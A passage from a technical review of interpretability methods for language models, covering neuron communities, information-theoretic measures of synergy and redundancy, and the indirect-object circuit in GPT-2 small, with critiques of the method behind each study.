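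The method has also been tested against neurons whose function was already known. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues had identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of the same model that add numbers, including in questions about months and hours. Of the 40 neurons with the highest attribution on plain addition, 17 were among these 28. A random 40 of the layer's 14,336 neurons would include fewer than one of them on average. For questions about weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 relevant neurons. These results validate the first step, the attribution, but not the grouping.

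Most communities have simple functions. Of the 5,281 that a language model labelled from examples, 42% concerned common phrases such as "each other", and 3.7% concerned retrieval or computation. The labels may contain errors. The method analyses only the last token, so it misses neurons that prepare information at earlier positions. It also assigns each neuron to a single community at each level of detail, although many neurons probably take part in several. A behaviour for which the method finds no community may therefore still depend on a small group of neurons.

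### From groups to circuits

The three approaches differ in what they predict and in how closely the prediction is tied to a cause.

| | Units | What joins them | What it predicts on new texts | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Residual-stream coordinates | Correlation across tokens | Perplexity and subject of the text | Zeroing hubs lowers MMLU accuracy |
| Liu and colleagues | MLP output coordinates | A shared independent source | Which coordinates vary together | Masking key networks impairs the model |
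| Shilov and colleagues | MLP neurons | Contribution to the same predictions | Which predictions a group controls | Removing or isolating a group changes or preserves a specific prediction |

Graph probing makes the most accurate predictions but explains the least. A linear probe with half a million weights does not explain why a text is hard for the model, and the hubs have no function beyond being necessary. For a circuit analyst, the hubs are mainly a list of coordinates to treat with care, because ablating a circuit that writes to one of them could damage the whole model and make the circuit look more important than it is.

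Functional networks could contribute candidate variables. For example, if the time course of a source rose whenever the text opened a bracket and fell when it closed, a researcher could look for the components that write and read that signal. But the researcher would first have to find such an interpretation for the source, and it's doubtful that the source would recur in larger models. ICA also allows a unit to belong to several networks, whereas communities at a given level of detail assign each unit to only one. Other researchers connect attention heads by their synergy, which can link components whose activations aren't correlated.

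Communities come closest to a circuit. Each has a describable function, and the tests show that removing the group disrupts that function while keeping the group preserves the prediction. Communities also help with redundancy, since an analyst who ablated the "an" neurons one at a time would discard them all. But the edges have no direction, so the graph doesn't show the order of operations. The neuron in layer 5 might detect the article and pass that information to the one in layer 14, or both might respond to the article independently and promote the same words. Patching the output of the earlier neuron and measuring the later one would distinguish these cases.

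The addition neurons would be a good test of the grouping. Feucht and colleagues found that they fall into sets that represent numbers with different periods, much like the circles of different frequencies in the modular-addition transformer. Shilov and colleagues independently found an addition community of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19. If communities reflect the organisation of the circuit, neurons with the same period should share a community more often than neurons with different periods. If they don't, the method may still find neurons that contribute to the same answers, but not the separate parts of the model's calculation.

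## Shared, redundant and synergistic information between components

Two neurons can together determine an output even when neither is correlated with it. A co-activation graph then has no edge linking either neuron to the output. Information theory can describe this case because it measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, whatever the form of the relationship, and it can treat a pair of neurons as one variable.

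### Mutual information and exclusive-or

The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a result known in advance has an entropy of 0. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces this uncertainty:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

The standard example of a joint effect is exclusive-or, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. Suppose the inputs are independent fair coin tosses. Learning $x_1$ leaves the output as uncertain as before, because the output still depends on $x_2$. So $I(X_1;Y)=0$ and, by symmetry, $I(X_2;Y)=0$. But the two inputs together determine the output, so $I(X_1,X_2;Y)=1$ bit.

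### Neural Information Flow

In an early attempt to use mutual information as the strength of an edge, Davis, Bhatt and colleagues (2019), in *On Network Science and Mutual Information for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proposed Neural Information Flow (NIF). For input feature $X_i$ and a later neuron or class $Q_k$, they give the formula

$$\mathrm{NIF} = I(X;Q_k) - \beta\sum_{j=1}^{i-1} I(X_i;X_j),$$

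with $\beta=0.0005$. The sum subtracts what the feature shares with features earlier in the list. As printed, the first term contains the whole input $X$ and is therefore the same for every feature. The formula makes more sense with $X_i$ in its place.

The method scores a feature's importance for a class by multiplying the NIF values along each path from the feature to the class and adding up the products. For example, a small network can compute exclusive-or as $y=h_1-2h_2$, with $h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$. The links from $x_1$ to $h_1$ and from $h_1$ to $y$ carry 0.5 and 1 bit, and the two links through $h_2$ carry 0.31 bits each. The path sum is about 0.60, so the method correctly scores $x_1$ as important even though $I(X_1;Y)=0$.

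In other networks the multiplication gives the wrong score, because the information a neuron receives from an input may not be the information it passes to the output. Suppose a neuron's activation is $2a+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent random bits, and the output depends only on $b$. The neuron shares 1 bit with $a$ and 1 bit with the output. The path from $a$ therefore scores $1\times1=1$, although $a$ has no influence on the output.

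The tests of NIF are also weak. Davis and colleagues removed neurons with zero activation from small classifiers of flowers and banknotes and found that accuracy hardly fell at first. But a ReLU neuron that is always off contributes nothing, so removing it is harmless whichever importance measure is used. They also used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare NIF's feature scores with the raw mutual information between features and classes. NIF had a statistic of 1.0 ($p=0.011$), while integrated gradients, an established method, had 0.25 ($p=0.996$). The statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so 1.0 means that the two sets of scores didn't overlap at all. NIF was therefore the worst match in the table, although Davis and colleagues conclude that it was the best. The $p$-values are what a common approximation gives for samples of only four values each. That fits the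 flower and banknote data, which have four features, better than the MNIST images that the text mentions.

### Why the value can depend on the bins

A trained network usually computes the same activation every time it receives the same input. If the inputs and activations are continuous, this makes the mutual information between the input and a neuron infinite. Entropy for continuous variables uses a probability density instead of probabilities, and the activation's entropy given the input is $-\infty$ because the input determines the activation exactly. Intuitively, a real number with unlimited decimal places can hold unlimited information. The first term of the NIF formula, taken literally, is therefore infinite. The mutual information between two single neurons may be finite, because the other neurons feeding the later one act as noise.

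Researchers often obtain a finite number by dividing the activations into bins, but the result depends on the bins. An activation spread evenly between 0 and 1 carries 3.3 bits about the input with 10 bins and 10 bits with 1,000. Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights also changes the result, even though it can leave the network's function unchanged. If the activations become 100 times smaller, they all fall into one bin of width 0.1 and the neuron seems to carry no information.

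If the bins are so narrow that each of 60,000 training images has its own, the mutual information is $\log_2 60{,}000\approx15.9$ bits for both a trained network and a random one, so it depends only on the dataset. Adding artificial noise also keeps the value finite, but the result depends on the noise level the analyst chooses. For a normally distributed activation, the value is 3.3 bits if the noise has a tenth of the activation's standard deviation and 6.6 bits if it has a hundredth.

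Estimators without bins can hide the problem. Davis and colleagues use one based on nearest neighbours,

$$\hat I = \psi(k) + \log N - \log(n_1+1) - \log(n_2+1),$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, $N$ is the number of samples, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ count the samples close to a given one in each variable. If one channel of a network copies another, $n_1$ and $n_2$ stay near $k$ however large the sample is. Doubling $N$ then adds one bit, so the estimate never settles.

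### Information about a message

The example with $2a+b$ fails because NIF doesn't measure what the information is about. In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019) track information about a specific message, a variable $M$ chosen by the analyst. Their motivation comes from neuroscience, where an experimenter may want to know whether information about a tool's identity reaches the brain's motor areas before or after the areas that recognise objects. Measures of influence such as Granger causality, which tests whether one signal helps to predict another, don't identify what information passes between regions. In certain feedback networks, the stronger Granger influence is even in the opposite direction to the message.

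One requirement for a definition of information flow is that information about the message $M$ can't vanish from a network and reappear later. The obvious definition, that a neuron with output $X$ carries information about $M$ if $I(M;X)>0$, violates this. Suppose one neuron transmits a random bit $W$ and another in the same layer transmits the exclusive-or of $M$ and $W$. Neither output alone carries information about $M$, but a later neuron can recover $M$ from the two together. By this definition, information about $M$ would vanish at the layer with the two neurons and reappear at the later one.

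The solution is to condition on other neurons. A neuron $V$ has $M$-information flow if there is some set $S$ of neurons in the same layer for which

$$I\big(M;X_V \mid X_S\big) > 0.$$

Once we know $W$, the other neuron determines $M$, and vice versa, so both have a flow of 1 bit. A discrete message also removes the infinity, since nothing can carry more than 1 bit about a yes-or-no variable.

### Whether flows suggest where to intervene

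Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, turned the definition into a numerical measure and tested it on small classifiers. A neuron's flow is the largest conditional mutual information over all sets $S$, and an edge's flow is the neuron's flow times the absolute value of the edge's weight. Computing this would require checking 32 sets per neuron in a layer of six neurons and $2^{299}$ per neuron in a layer of 300.

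To estimate the information, they trained classifiers to predict the message from activations. If the message is a fair coin toss and a classifier predicts it with accuracy $a$ on new data, then

$$I(M;X) \ge 1 - H_b(1-a),$$

where $H_b$ is the entropy of a biased coin. An accuracy of 90% guarantees at least 0.53 bits. The conditional information is the difference between two such estimates. A difference between two lower bounds isn't itself a bound, and it can even be negative, in which case they set it to zero. The result also depends on the classifier. A linear one did very poorly on their synthetic data, and so did a fast estimator based on correlations.

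The networks had learned biased decisions, so the study could test the flow of two messages. On US census data, for example, the networks predicted whether a person's income was high, and the sample linked high income to being male. The desirable message was income and the undesirable one was sex. The study removed one edge at a time from 100 networks per setting and compared the edge's flow with the change in the output's accuracy or bias. A negative correlation in the table means that removing edges with more flow tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy or bias.

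| Data | Hidden neurons | Accuracy, first layer | Accuracy, last layer | Bias, first layer | Bias, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 3 | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.47 | −0.03 |
| Census | 3 | −0.77 | −0.11 | −0.52 | −0.18 |
| Census | 6 | −0.57 | −0.04 | −0.62 | −0.10 |
| MNIST | 30 | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.04 | +0.12 |

Flow predicted the effect of removing an edge fairly well in the early layers of tiny networks, but hardly at all in the last layers or on MNIST. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the weak last-layer results to the two output neurons encoding the same decision, so that cutting an edge to one leaves the other intact. For MNIST, they suggest that no single edge matters much in a larger network.

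Part of the success may come from the weights alone, since an edge's flow includes its weight and they don't report how well the weight predicts by itself. Their experiments on whole neurons avoid this problem by selecting neurons with the highest ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow, which doesn't involve the outgoing weights. Gradually weakening these neurons reduced bias by almost ten percentage points on the synthetic data and lowered accuracy by about two. In the smaller census network, it gave a better trade-off between bias and accuracy than pruning random neurons.

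Still, two counterexamples show that measuring flow can't replace an intervention. A neuron may carry a lot of information about the message but have outgoing weights of zero, so removing it changes nothing. A neuron with no flow may also control whether the message reaches the output. Let the message $M$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the output be $\mathrm{ReLU}(M+W)$, where an independent neuron $W$ is 0 or −2 with equal probability. When $W$ is −2, it blocks the message, so the output carries only 0.31 bits about $M$ on average. Silencing $W$ raises this to 1 bit, although $W$ has no information about $M$ on its own and adds none to what the transmitting neuron carries.

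### Splitting information into four parts

Message flow combines all the ways in which a neuron can be informative. Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, separates them. It splits the information that two sources have about a target into four parts: redundant information, available from either source; information unique to each of the two sources; and synergistic information, available only from both together. The parts must satisfy

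$$\begin{aligned}
I(X_1,X_2;Y) &= \mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Un}_1+\mathrm{Un}_2+\mathrm{Syn},\\
I(X_1;Y) &= \mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Un}_1,\\
I(X_2;Y) &= \mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Un}_2.
\end{aligned}$$

These three equations have four unknowns, so one of the parts needs its own definition. A common choice is minimum mutual information (MMI), which sets the redundancy to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$. The table uses MMI for fair binary sources, which are independent except in the first row.

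| Target | $I(X_1;Y)$ | $I(X_2;Y)$ | Joint | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Y=X_1=X_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both inputs are 1 (AND) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| The pair $(X_1,X_2)$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows agree with intuition, but the AND row depends on the definition. If independent sources can't be redundant, the synergy of AND falls from 0.50 to 0.19. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, calculate 0.31 with a definition based on privacy, which measures how much one could reveal about the target without revealing anything about either source alone.

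The last row is the most troubling because MMI assigns one bit of redundancy to two independent coin tosses, which share no information and each make up half of the target. The equations then require one bit of synergy as well. Williams and Beer's original definition, $I_{\min}$, gives the same result.

### A synergistic core in language models

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) applies a decomposition of this kind to attention heads. It follows an analysis of brain scans in which Andrea Luppi and colleagues found a "synergistic core" in regions associated with complex thought. The method has four steps.

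1. Give the model 60 prompts, from correcting a sentence to writing a comforting dialogue, and let it generate 100 tokens for each. At every token, record the length (the L2 norm) of each head's output vector.
2. For each pair of heads, take the information that their two current values carry about their two next values. Dividing both the present and the future into redundant, unique and synergistic parts gives 4 × 4 = 16 terms.
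3. Keep two of these terms, synergy that remains synergy and redundancy that remains redundancy, and average them over all pairs that include a given head.
4. Rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy and subtract one rank from the other. The result is the head's synergy–redundancy rank.

In models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the rank was highest in the middle layers and lowest near the input and output. The same pattern appeared in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where the units were experts (subnetworks, only some of which are used for each token). Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also analysed snapshots of Pythia-1B during training and found that the pattern was absent at the start and developed gradually, so it isn't a fixed property of the architecture.

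They then switched off heads in order of their synergy rank, which changed the model's predictions more than switching them off in random order. In another test, they added Gaussian noise to the weights of a quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic heads and least when it was in the most redundant ones.

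Finally, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further while updating only the most synergistic half of its heads, the most redundant half or a random half, with five runs for each. Under reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, updating the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH. Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the spread between runs and corrected for small samples, was about 1.4 over random heads and 5.0 over redundant heads. Under supervised training on worked solutions, accuracy did not differ significantly. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that synergy supports generalisation, which others have found to be stronger under reinforcement learning than under supervised training.

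### Layers, training data and checkpoints

The comparison groups had the same number of parameters, but the paper describes no control matched for layer. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so removing the most synergistic quarter may take out nearly all the heads in several of those layers, while removing a random quarter leaves each layer with about three quarters of its heads. Removing random heads from the same layers would be a fairer comparison. The paper cites conflicting studies on whether middle layers are dispensable or essential, so it isn't clear how much of the damage is due to the heads' layer alone.

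The same applies to fine-tuning, because updating the redundant half mostly means updating layers near the input and output, which may be worse places to learn mathematics. The two kinds of training also used different data. The supervised runs used OpenMathInstruct-2 and the reinforcement learning runs used the training problems of MATH, so the difference between their results could come from the data as well as from the method.

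For each reinforcement learning run, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues evaluate six checkpoints between steps 2,500 and 5,000 on MATH and report the highest score. The best of six independent noisy scores is on average 1.27 standard deviations too high. This inflates the results of all three groups, but more so for any group whose scores fluctuate more. Choosing the checkpoint on separate problems would avoid the bias. The advantage over redundant heads is too large for this bias to explain easily, but the advantage over random heads is less certain. With five runs per group, a $g$ of 1.4 corresponds to a $p$-value of about 0.04 in an ordinary t-test.

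### What an output norm leaves out

A head's output is a high-dimensional vector, and its direction determines what the head contributes. If a head writes "Paris" once and "Rome" another time, the two vectors may have the same length, and the head's time series is then flat. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that using the norm is a simplification.

The norm is also partly arbitrary because it is measured before the head's final matrix maps the output into the residual stream. One can insert any invertible matrix before that step and cancel it in the final matrix without changing the model's output. Unless the inserted matrix is a rotation or reflection, it changes the lengths by factors that can differ between tokens. Measuring the vector that the head adds to the residual stream would solve this.

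Variation in context length may create some of the redundancy. If a head averages over $n$ unrelated vectors, the norm of the average falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, so it would drop by about 60% as the context grows from 20 to 120 tokens. Heads that attend broadly would share this decline and look redundant, regardless of what information they carry.

### Synergy between heads that do not interact

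The choice of redundancy measure could affect the main result. The study's methods section lists $I_{\min}$, but Riedl and Rosas say the study used MMI, and Rosas co-wrote it. The last row of the earlier table is a reason for caution whichever measure was used.

Suppose two heads never interact. The current norm of each gives $a$ bits of information about its own next norm and none about the other's. The target in step 2 is the pair of next norms, so this matches the example of the two coin tosses, with $a$ bits in place of 1. An ordinary decomposition with MMI yields a synergy of $a$ bits.

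In the version with 16 terms, applying MMI to both the present and the future gives $a$ for each head's own persistence, $a$ for redundancy that becomes synergy and $a$ for synergy that becomes redundancy. Four mixed terms between unique and synergistic information are $-a$ each. The terms must sum to $2a$, so the persistent synergy is $2a$, while the persistent redundancy is zero. Two independent heads therefore rank at the synergistic end if each is predictable from its own past.

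The synergistic core could then consist of heads whose norms are steady but unlike those of other heads. Training might produce this pattern by making the middle heads less alike, without any of them integrating information. The bias could also contribute to the resemblance to the brain, because the same kind of analysis produced both results. In both cases, the synergy graph was highly connected and the redundancy graph divided more clearly into communities. If the synergy between unrelated heads depends mainly on how predictable each one is, the synergy graph will link all predictable heads and form few communities.

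One can check this by pairing a head's time series from one response with another head's series from a different response. The pairing preserves how predictable each head is but removes any interaction within a response. If the middle layers still appear synergistic, the measure isn't detecting integration. Another check is to use a redundancy measure that gives zero for the two coin tosses. Riedl and Rosas recommend both a suitable null model and a second redundancy measure from a different family. They report a second measure for a study of cooperating language models, but not for the synergistic core. That study used MMI and $I_{\min}$, which agree on the coin tosses, so comparing them can't reveal this problem.

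### Claims of emergence

Researchers describe attention heads, groups of AI agents and teams of people and AI as more than the sum of their parts, often without a shared definition. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the system's task. This criterion makes claims of emergence testable and is stricter than observing that a large model can do something a small one can't.

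By this criterion, the synergistic core isn't yet evidence of emergence. Its decomposition measures information about the heads' own next output norms, not about whether the model solves the problem. The ablations measure the effect on performance, but they don't establish that the heads carry synergistic information about the answer. Riedl and Rosas warn that synergy found by observation differs from synergy found by intervention.

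They also describe several formal tests of emergence, which can disagree. The test of "emergence capacity" asks whether pairs of parts have positive synergy about their joint future. With MMI, two independent but predictable parts pass it. Another test takes a feature $V$ of the whole system and calculates

$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+\ell}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+\ell}),$$

where $X_k$ are the parts and $\ell$ is the time step. If $V$ is the pair of independent parts, this gives $2a-a-a=0$, the right answer. Its weakness is that it subtracts redundant information once for every part that carries it, so a negative value doesn't rule out synergy.

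One of their conjectures is that grokking is a shift from redundancy to synergy when test accuracy jumps. In addition modulo 113, if both input numbers are random, neither alone gives any information about the remainder, but together they determine all $\log_2 113\approx6.8$ bits of it, as in exclusive-or. This synergy seems to fit the conjecture, but it can't distinguish memorisation from the general rule, because a network needs both numbers in either case.

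The finished circuit even suggests the opposite for some of its parts. It represents the sum on five circles, and because 113 is prime, the exact position on any one circle determines the answer. The five circles therefore carry the same information about the answer, and a decomposition that treats them as the parts would show redundancy at the end of training. Treating single neurons as the parts might give a different result, so testing the conjecture requires specifying the parts first.

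### Components that single ablations miss

In the simplest cases, components whose importance appears only when several are removed together are redundant rather than synergistic. The table compares two ways a pair of neurons can transmit a one-bit message $M$ to the output. Removing a neuron means setting it to zero.

| What the two neurons carry | Type of information | Lost by removing one | Lost by removing both |
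|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ and $M$, and the output reads either | Redundant | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| $W$ and the exclusive-or of $M$ and $W$ | Synergistic | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Ablating neurons one at a time identifies both neurons in a synergistic pair, because removing either one destroys the information they carry together. It misses both neurons in a redundant pair, because either one can supply the information without the other. The six neurons behind the article "an" in Llama 3.1 8B are redundant in this way.

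The redundancy score may therefore be the more useful half of the decomposition for circuit analysis. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form more than 500,000 pairs and 178 million groups of three. These are too many to ablate, but researchers could use a redundancy score to choose which to try. The score would have to measure redundancy about the behaviour under study, such as whether the next word should start with a vowel, and not about the future norms of the heads.

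High redundancy doesn't guarantee that one component can replace another, because later layers may be unable to use the remaining copy. In the modular-addition network, any one circle contains the answer, but the output layer still needs the other circles to separate the correct answer clearly from nearby ones.

Pairwise scores are also better suited to finding copies than to finding larger synergies. If six neurons carry the same information, every pair among them is redundant, so pairwise scores can identify the whole group. But if the output is 1 when an odd number of three random bits are 1, and 0 otherwise, no pair of the bits contains any information about the output, and a pairwise analysis finds nothing. The six "an" neurons would make a good first test because their activations should carry redundant information about whether the text ends in "an". A score that fails to group them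 is unlikely to find unidentified backups.

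## Routes of information checked against known circuits

Mutual information and synergy describe how activations vary together over many inputs. "Flow" can also mean the path that contributions take through a model as it processes a single prompt. Each component of a transformer adds a vector to the residual stream, so researchers can trace these contributions through the computation graph. A route traced this way may still pass through components that have no effect on the answer. Researchers can check for this by comparing the route with one of the few circuits already worked out by intervention.

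### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

The best-known of these circuits is in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model continues the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and others of the same form. The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule for finding it is to list the names so far, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

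The measure of success was the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". A logit is the score the model gives to a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities. On average, the logit for "Mary" was 3.56 higher, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 over "John".

Their main tool is activation patching, which overwrites a component's activation with its value on a different prompt, called the counterfactual. Here the counterfactual had the same grammar but three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the rule gives no answer. If overwriting a head's output changes the logit difference, the head must carry information that differs between the prompts.

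Ordinary patching can't distinguish a head that affects the output directly from one that works through other heads. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Choose a sending head and a receiver, which may be the output or the input of a later head.
3. Recompute what the receiver gets, with the sender's counterfactual output in place of the original and all other heads held at their original values.
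4. Let the model continue from the receiver as usual and record the change in the logit difference.

The researchers started at the output and worked backwards. They could patch three inputs to each attention head: its queries, keys and values. The match between the query at the current token and the keys of earlier tokens determines where the head attends, and the head copies information from the values at those tokens. The search identified 26 heads in seven classes.

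| Class | Attends | Function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | From the last token to "Mary" | Copy the name to the output | Patching the path to the output lowers the logit difference |
| Negative name movers | From the last token to "Mary" | Write against the name they attend to | Patching the path to the output raises the logit difference |
| S-inhibition heads | From the last token to the second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" | Patching the path to the name movers' queries shifts their attention to "John" |
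| Duplicate token heads | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is repeated, and where | Patching the path to the S-inhibition heads' values lowers the logit difference |
| Induction heads | From the second "John" to the token after the first | Give the same signal | Same path, plus tests on repeated random tokens |
| Previous token heads | From the token after the first "John" back to "John" | Let the induction heads find that token | Patching the path to the induction heads' keys changes the logit difference |
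| Backup name movers | Varies | Copy the name if the name movers are missing | Their effect appears after removal of the name movers |

When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a name, each of the three name mover heads put that name among its top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also separated two signals that reach the name movers, the identity of the repeated name and its position. Altering the position signal from the duplicate token and induction heads had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8%.

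With all other heads replaced by their averages over counterfactual prompts, the circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. The circuit also implies a testable prediction. If its rule depends on repetition, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. Inserting the sentence "Mary had a good day" before the final clause raised the share of prompts on which the model ranked "John" above "Mary" from 0.7% to 23%. With an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%.

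The circuit is an imperfect reference for checking other methods. It leaves out the MLPs, although removing all of them after the first layer makes the model fail the task. Wang and colleagues also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 in logit difference. A head that a method selects from outside the circuit may therefore still contribute to the task.

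*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose the task partly because the model gets some prompts wrong, and measured an accuracy of 79.7%. Wang and colleagues reported 99.3%, but they counted a prompt as correct whenever the model scored "Mary" above "John", even if it scored a third word above both.

### How to extract a route

Patching needs a suitable counterfactual and many model runs. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, replace it with an attribution method that needs one run on one prompt. The nodes of their graph are the residual stream states at each token after each attention step and each MLP. Each state is a sum of vectors, and each edge is one vector in that sum. This vector may be the previous state, the output of an MLP, or what one head copies from one token.

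They can split attention this way because they treat the attention weights and the scaling in the normalisation steps as constants for the given prompt. The edges therefore show what a head copied but not why it attended where it did. In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. They can still appear in a route because they write to the residual stream at the last token, but the route doesn't show their effect on the name movers' attention.

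If a node is the sum $y=z_1+\dots+z_m$, the score of an edge depends on how close its vector is to the whole sum:

$$\mathrm{prox}(z_j,y)=\max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert z_j-y\rVert_1,\;0\big),\qquad \mathrm{imp}(z_j,y)=\frac{\mathrm{prox}(z_j,y)}{\sum_k \mathrm{prox}(z_k,y)}.$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. Suppose a node receives the previous state and the outputs of two heads. Their sum is $y=(4,2)$, which has norm 6.

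| Incoming vector | Distance to $y$ | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous state, (3, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Head A, (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Head B, (−1, 1) | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm starts at the final state of the last token, scores the edges that enter it, and keeps those above a threshold $\tau$. It repeats this for the node at the lower end of each kept edge until it reaches the input. Ferrando and Voita use thresholds of 0.01 to 0.04, so in the example the algorithm keeps head A and drops head B.

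But head B supplies half of the second coordinate. If later layers read only that coordinate, head B is the only one of the two heads that matters. The score measures resemblance to the whole sum, regardless of which parts later layers use. It also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees changes the importance of the previous state from 0.67 to 0.60 and that of head A from 0.33 to 0.40.

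The threshold applies to each node separately. A path of four edges, each with an importance of 0.05, passes a threshold of 0.04, even though their product is about six in a million. A route can therefore include long side branches that contribute almost nothing to the final state.

### Agreement with the known circuit

To compare routes with the circuit, Ferrando and Voita counted how often, over many prompts, each head had at least one edge in the route. Most of the heads they found were in the circuit, but several others appeared in almost every route. When they subtracted the frequencies for counterfactual prompts with three different names, these general-purpose heads disappeared. They plot the agreement but don't give an overall rate of hits and false alarms.

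Their method took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 prompts. ACDC, an automated search based on patching, takes 8 minutes according to its developers, so their method is about 100 times faster. This speedup is relative to exact patching. Attribution patching approximates the same interventions with gradients, and the number of runs it needs doesn't grow with the number of edges.

The subtraction also removed the previous token heads, which belong to the circuit. Ferrando and Voita consider this a refinement, since these heads are important on both kinds of prompt and so are not specific to the task. But activation frequency measures only how often a head wrote something, not what it wrote. A previous token head is equally active when it writes about "John" on one prompt and "Tom" on the other, although exchanging these outputs can change the answer.

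### One prompt or two

A second comparison led Ferrando and Voita to criticise patching. Michael Hanna and colleagues had found a circuit for prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. For patching, they used a counterfactual prompt in which the first year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that the circuit's heads were just as active on this prompt, but less active when the first year ended in 00. They argue that a year ending in 01 still requires the model to compare numbers, because 00 would be a wrong completion, and that patching is fragile if its result depends on such a choice of counterfactual.

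The results are compatible because a head may write "above 32" on one prompt and "above 01" on the other. It is then equally active on both, but patching it changes the answer. A counterfactual of 01 therefore shows which heads carry the threshold, and 00 may show when the model makes the comparison at all. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the counterfactual largely defines the task. For instance, if it replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one.

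The argument for using a single prompt is stronger for ordinary text, where nobody has designed a counterfactual for each sentence. Comparing two prompts also hides what they share, including components that the model needs for both. Ferrando and Voita scored components of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 sentences of web text. In many layers, the most important heads attended to the previous token or joined the pieces of a split word. Some of the heads that mattered most for addition were among the least important on web text.

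An analysis of the weights provided useful independent evidence that the heads specialise. Heads active on computer code, for example, promoted tokens such as "return" and "iPhone". This doesn't show that the model needs these heads for code. Ablating them on both code and other text would test this.

At the first full stop in a text, almost all components in the middle layers had an importance near zero, which may partly reflect how importance is scored. Ferrando and Voita report that, for later tokens, this position functions like the start-of-text marker. If the residual stream has extreme activations there, like those that may produce hubs in co-activation graphs, any ordinary update is a tiny share of the sum and so scores near zero.

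### Large contributions that cancel

A contribution can also be large where it enters the stream but absent from the final state. Suppose the stream is (8, 0) and a head adds (0, 6). The head's importance at this node is 6/14, or 0.43. A later MLP then adds (0, −6), which restores the stream to (8, 0). At that node, the previous state has an importance of 1 and the MLP has an importance of 0. The route therefore includes the head but omits the MLP that cancelled its contribution. If the MLP added (0, −6) only because of the head's contribution, ablating the head would leave the output unchanged.

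*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) presents flow graphs that go down to single MLP neurons and label each node with a word. The labels come from the logit lens, which treats an intermediate vector as if it were the model's final state and reads off the most probable next token. To keep the graph readable, Katz and Belinkov retain only the edges with the highest attention scores or the strongest activations.

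On the prompt about Mary and John, their graph of layer 10 agrees with the known circuit. Name movers have "Mary" among their top words, while a negative name mover ranks "Mary" last in the vocabulary. The combined output of the layer's attention heads decodes to "John", and "Mary" gets a probability of only about 2%. But once this output is added to the residual stream, the model predicts "Mary" with a probability of almost 93%. The attention step's own label is therefore a misleading guide to the model's prediction at that point.

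Katz and Belinkov compare a single prompt with the circuit and say that their tool doesn't replace the patching experiments. They also acknowledge that they ran no causal tests and that weakly activated neurons might matter. Strongly activated neurons can also be uninformative. In each of the last six layers of GPT-2 medium, at least one neuron was among the 100 most active on over 85% of prompts. These neurons had unusually flat word distributions, so they probably change the prediction little. Like the general-purpose heads in the routes, they appear in a graph without explaining a particular answer.

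### Relevance along whole paths

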